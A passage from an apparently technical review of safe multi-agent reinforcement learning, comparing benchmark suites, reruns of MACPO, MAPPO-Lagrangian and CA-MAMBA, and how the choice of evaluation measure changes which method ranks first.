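### What the suites charge for

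Gu and colleagues built two suites to test MACPO. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, each agent moves some of the joints of one simulated robot. In "Ant 4×2", for example, four agents each control two joints of a four-legged robot. The cost comes from crashing into unsafe areas. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite applies the same idea to robot arms that have to put a peg into a hole.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also splits robots among agents. In its team tasks, the cost comes from moving too fast. A robot can be split in many ways, but the developers set speed limits for only eight of them, according to the suite's documentation page *Safe Multi-Agent*. The suite also has tasks in which one or more agents control two robot hands. These tasks run on Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses graphics processors, and they limit the hands' joints because a policy that works in simulation may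 strain real hands enough to damage them.

The newest suite, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. On three tasks it shares with Safety-Gymnasium, its simulator peaked at 25 to 180 times the older suite's speed. It has no tasks for teams, which the paper leaves to future work.

| Suite | Learners | Source of cost | Costs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
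| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Several, sharing one robot | Unsafe areas | One in the published results |
| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | Several, sharing robot arms | Unsafe areas | One in the published results |
| Safety-Gymnasium, speed tasks | Several, sharing one robot | Excess speed | One, shared by the team |
| Safety-Gymnasium, robot hands | One or more, controlling two hands | Joint limits | Not stated in the documentation |
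| CRAX | One | Hazards, speed, height, contact or boundaries | One |

In theory, Gu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both let each agent have any number of costs, each with its own limit, but in the speed tasks every agent receives the same team cost. Yao and colleagues had a similar problem with a single learner. Their source tasks had one cost each, so they had to add the others.

Splitting one body among agents also leaves out much of what makes teams difficult. Agents that each control half of an ant, for example, can't collide at a junction or give way to each other.

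### Rerunning MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained both methods of Gu and colleagues on three of the speed tasks. They used the code and default settings in SafePO, the algorithm library that Ji and colleagues released with their suite. In Ant 2×4, two agents each control four joints, and in HalfCheetah 2×3, two agents each control three joints of a two-legged robot.

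The robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it exceeds the speed limit. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so a cost limit of 25 allows the robot to speed in 2.5% of the steps. A cost limit of 0.2 allows one speeding step every five episodes.

Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost, with an asterisk if the cost is above the limit. The columns are for one million (1M) and ten million (10M) interactions, meaning steps in the simulated environment.

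| Task and cost limit | MACPO, 1M | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1M | MACPO, 10M | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2×4, 25 | 268 / 0.2 | 439 / 0.1 | 798 / 10.5 | 1,580 / 1.4 |
| Ant 2×4, 0.2 | 299 / 0.19 | 520 / 0.29* | 859 / 1.21* | 1,549 / 0.13 |
| Ant 4×2, 25 | 374 / 0.3 | 562 / 0.3 | 1,287 / 23.6 | 1,866 / 0.1 |
| Ant 4×2, 1 | 315 / 0.60 | 552 / 0.92 | 1,098 / 3.36* | 1,723 / 0.43 |
| HalfCheetah 2×3, 25 | 207 / 0.0 | 791 / 0.2 | 1,374 / 22.0 | 1,141 / 0.0 |
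| HalfCheetah 2×3, 5 | 181 / 0.00 | 775 / 0.23 | 1,317 / 5.00 | 1,138 / 0.10 |

After one million interactions, nearly every cost is within its limit, but only because the robots have barely learned to move. After ten million, both methods meet the limit of 25 on every task. MAPPO-Lagrangian also meets all three tight limits, while MACPO meets only the one for HalfCheetah, where its average cost is exactly at the limit.

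MAPPO-Lagrangian's success at the tight limits is less impressive because its costs were already 1.4, 0.1 and 0.0 with a limit of 25. On two of the three tasks, those policies would have met the tight limit too. On HalfCheetah, keeping costs this low may have reduced its reward, since MACPO got a higher reward at both limits.

The averages also don't show individual failures. MAPPO-Lagrangian's three runs on Ant 2×4 had an average cost of 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is only possible if at least one run's cost was above 0.2. On Ant 4×2, the average was 0.43 and the standard deviation 0.59, so at least one run must have exceeded its limit of 1.

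Each cell is based on three training runs, except MACPO's on HalfCheetah at a limit of 25, which is based on two. Tomilin and colleagues measured how much extra runs improve precision on single-agent tasks. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval typically extended about 90% of the average in each direction. This fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed the interval only slowly.

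The reruns use a different cost from the original MACPO experiments, in which Gu and colleagues counted contact with obstacles instead of speeding. Their limits were 0.2 on the two Ant tasks and 5 on HalfCheetah. They trained MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian five times each, and in their plotted curves both methods' costs quickly fell to about zero. The tight limits in the reruns are numerically close to theirs, but one step of speeding isn't equivalent to one step in contact with an obstacle. In the reruns, as in the original tests, MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO. MACPO's violations of the tight limits appeared only in the reruns, and they may come from the different cost, the different code or both.

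### Training on imagined episodes

Shmueli and Shperberg ran these comparisons to test their own method, CA-MAMBA, which aims to need fewer interactions. It learns a world model, a network that simulates the environment, and trains the policy mostly inside it. The method repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode in the real environment and store what they observed, what they did, and the rewards and costs.
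2. The world model trains on stored episodes to predict each agent's next internal state, the reward and each agent's cost. The agents' models exchange messages about their previous actions and states.
3. Starting from stored situations, the model imagines 14 steps ahead, and the agents improve their policies on the imagined rewards and costs.
4. One multiplier for the whole team rises or falls according to the cost of the real episode.

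A policy that looks safe in imagination may not be safe in reality. For the 14 imagined steps, Shmueli and Shperberg prove that:

real cost − imagined cost = Σₜ γᵗ (Bₜ + γVₜ)

Bₜ is the average error in the predicted cost of step t. Vₜ is the average error in the remaining cost that comes from mispredicting the next state. In principle, bounds on the cost error and the next-state error would give a safety margin. The next-state error lies between 0 and 1, and if its bound is above 0.16, the margin is larger than any gap the model could produce. The best estimate from the HalfCheetah training data gives a bound of 0.73 per agent, so the margin is useless in practice.

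Imagined cost was lower than real cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third on the two tasks where the gap was measured with the standard multiplier. This is why the multiplier uses real costs. If it used imagined costs that were a third too low, a limit of 25 would let the real cost settle at 37.5. On HalfCheetah, the version with imagined costs ended at an average cost of 87, although its three runs varied widely.

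Real costs can't fix every error in the model. If the model has never learned that an action is dangerous, real costs keep raising the multiplier, but it multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the policy never changes.

The next table shows CA-MAMBA's rewards and costs after one million interactions. The tight limits are 0.2, 1 and 5 as before, and the last column uses a multiplier step ten times as large.

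| Task | Limit 25 | Tight limit | Tight limit, larger step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2×4 | 1,836 / 17.4 | 2,268 / 24.3* | 1,618 / 4.1* |
| Ant 4×2 | 1,574 / 0.5 | 1,241 / 2.5* | 1,559 / 4.2* |
| HalfCheetah 2×3 | 2,527 / 16.6 | 1,974 / 18.2* | 1,481 / 4.6 |

With a limit of 25, CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as the other two methods did after one million interactions. Even after ten million interactions, only MAPPO-Lagrangian on Ant 4×2 earned more. However, the reward on Ant 2×4 is very uncertain. Its standard deviation over three runs was 678, which gives a 95% interval from about 150 to 3,500.

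At the tight limits, the multiplier rises too slowly. Each episode changes it by 0.00004 times the excess cost, and a million interactions on HalfCheetah are only 1,000 episodes. For the multiplier to rise from near zero to 1, the cost would have to exceed the limit by an average of 25 throughout training.

On HalfCheetah, fixing the multiplier at 1 worked better than adjusting it. All six runs with the fixed multiplier ended within the limit of 5, with about the same reward as the adjustable one. CA-MAMBA rescales the reward and cost signals before combining them, so a multiplier of 1 gives them equal weight on any task. This makes a fixed multiplier easier to choose than an ordinary penalty weight, but it still has to be chosen with care. In a StarCraft battle, a multiplier of 1 cut average losses from 5.28 units to 1.75, while a multiplier of 5 made the team avoid fighting and lose every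 battle.

### Counting casualties in StarCraft

Shmueli and Shperberg also added a cost to a standard set of StarCraft battles, in which each agent controls one unit. The cost counts the units the team loses. If the battle ends with enemies still alive, the cost normally counts the surviving units too, so a team can't keep its cost low by running away.

The tests covered 24 combinations of battle and limit. After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both other methods in 23 combinations and won more often in 22. On the median combination, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed 10 to 20 times as many interactions to match CA-MAMBA. With 50 times as many, MAPPO-Lagrangian did better on both measures in 18 combinations.

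Losing a battle raises this cost, so a team can lower it just by learning to win. The 23 out of 24 result therefore reflects learning speed more than safety. A second cost, which penalizes units for moving too close together, better separates safety from learning speed. With this cost, CA-MAMBA after 100,000 interactions still won more often than MACPO after a million in nine of ten battles, but it had the lower cost in only four.

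Half of the 24 combinations allowed no casualties, and only MAPPO-Lagrangian met such a limit, in one battle. Of the 12 looser limits, CA-MAMBA met five. After five million interactions, MACPO also met five and MAPPO-Lagrangian met eight.

CA-MAMBA uses fewer interactions than MAPPO-Lagrangian but can take longer to train. In a battle of eight against eight, CA-MAMBA took about 16 hours for 100,000 interactions, while MAPPO-Lagrangian took about 6 hours for a million. CA-MAMBA makes most sense where interactions are hard to collect, as on real robots. But its average safety cost on Ant 2×4 reached 83 during training, against a limit of 25, and exceeding the limit by that much on a real robot could do damage.

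### Ten papers, few shared tests

The table below lists ten papers from 2023 to 2026, drawn from the methods discussed in this and earlier sections. Each tests several learners, several costs or both. The table shows how much these experiments differ, but the search was not systematic, so there may be others.

| Paper | Learners | Costs with limits | Tasks | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 1 | 2–3 | Circling and navigating robots | Reward, worst cost relative to its limit |
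| Yang and colleagues | 4, or a fleet of 500 vehicles | 2–3 team averages | Treasure hunt, ride-hailing | Reward or revenue, average costs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Up to 6 | 1 per agent | Walking robots | Reward, average cost |
| Du and colleagues | 3–96 | 1 per agent | Reaching separate goals | Collisions, success rate |
| Choi and colleagues | 3–16 | None, but a minimum distance at every step | Drones, air taxis | Near-collisions, travel time |
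| Patel and Truong | Several | 1 for the team | Running and navigating robots | Best reward within the limit |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3–6 | Shared costs, with separate multipliers for individual ones | Transport, navigation, traffic | Success without violation |
| Cao and colleagues | 3–4 | 1 for the team | Buildings, driving | Total reward, average cost |
| Guo and colleagues | 3–21 | None, but constraints at every step | Navigation, drones | Agents that stay safe, and that also arrive |
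| Shmueli and Shperberg | 2 to more than 20 | 1 for the team | Speed limits, StarCraft | Reward or win rate, average cost |

The studies also used few training runs. Cao and colleagues used three per result, Yao and colleagues five, and Zheng and colleagues six. Tomilin and colleagues used ten in most of their single-agent tests.

Research groups rarely build on one another's results. Zhao and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Shmueli and Shperberg each retrained MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on tasks they chose themselves. Lim and Yoo went further than most by reusing Yao and colleagues' constraint configurations.

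The results of this retraining don't establish a ranking, partly because the limits have no common scale. Zhao and colleagues allowed half the cost of an unconstrained team, Patel and Truong allowed 25, and Du and colleagues allowed one collision per agent. Training length also matters. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned almost four times as much reward as MACPO after one million interactions, but less than MACPO after ten million.

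Settings unrelated to safety can also determine how methods rank. In CRAX's block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far each update could move the policy. This change alone raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had beaten them. A group that tunes its own method carefully and runs the others at default settings can therefore report a lead that has little to do with its new idea.

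### The choice of measure changes the winner

Suppose three methods control a delivery robot whose wear must average at most 10 per run and whose noise must average at most 1. Each method gets ten test runs:

- Method A always has a wear of 2 and a noise of 1.2, and always delivers the package.
- Method B has a wear of 5 and a noise of 0.5 in nine runs, and delivers in three of them. In the tenth run, the wear is 5 but the noise is 15.5.
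- Method C has a wear of 14 in five runs and 4 in the other five. Its noise is always 0.4, and it always delivers.

The total cost in the next table is the sum of wear and noise. The worst normalised cost is the larger of average wear and average noise after each is divided by its limit. A run is a safe success if the robot delivers the package and stays within both limits.

| Method | Average total cost | Runs over a limit | Worst normalised cost | Safe success |
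|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 100% | 1.2 | 0% |
| B | 7.0 | 10% | 2.0 | 30% |
| C | 9.4 | 50% | 0.9 | 50% |

A has the lowest total cost, B breaks a limit in the fewest runs, and C has the lowest normalised cost and the most safe deliveries. Only C meets both limits on average, as a constrained Markov decision process requires, but half its runs have too much wear. The total cost also depends on the units. If noise is measured in units a tenth the size, the totals for A, B and C become 14, 25 and 13, so C has the lowest total cost as well.

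Published results show the same effect. Tomilin and colleagues compared eight methods on CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty. They counted how often each method stayed within the cost limit and how often it had the highest reward among those that did. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96% of combinations but had the highest reward in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit, stayed within it in 71% but had the highest reward in eight. Which is better depends on how much a violation matters.

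### What a combined test would need

A test of several costs and several learners could start with three delivery robots. Each would have its own limits on wear and noise, and the team would share a limit on collisions, for a total of seven limits. The environment would have to report all seven costs separately, because nobody can recover them from their sum.

The designers should also publish a joint policy that meets all seven limits. Otherwise, when a method fails, nobody can tell whether the task was possible. In a version small enough to solve exactly, they could calculate the best reward with and without a shared random signal, which would reveal the duality gap. They should be able to adjust how strongly wear and noise conflict. They should also be able to replay a collision with one robot's action changed, to check whether a method penalizes the robots that could have prevented it.

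The results for every method should list each cost relative to its limit, the share of runs with a violation, the safe-success rate and the violations during training, because a single score would lose too much information.

None of the ten papers contains such a test, though some come close. Yang and colleagues trained teams under two or three limits at once, but these applied to team averages, not to individual agents. In CMIX, from 2021, up to 60 simulated vehicles had to meet several requirements at once, again as a team. Chen and colleagues used two agents and two safety scores. Their example is small enough to solve exactly, but each agent has only two possible actions.

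The work involved partly explains the gap. Testing five methods at three degrees of conflict and three team sizes, with ten runs each, would take 450 training runs. Shmueli and Shperberg needed 0.7 hours per million interactions for MAPPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah. At that speed, a run of ten million interactions would take about 7 hours, and all 450 would take one graphics processor more than four months. A simulator as fast as CRAX's could shorten this to days, but someone would first have to add the other robots and costs.
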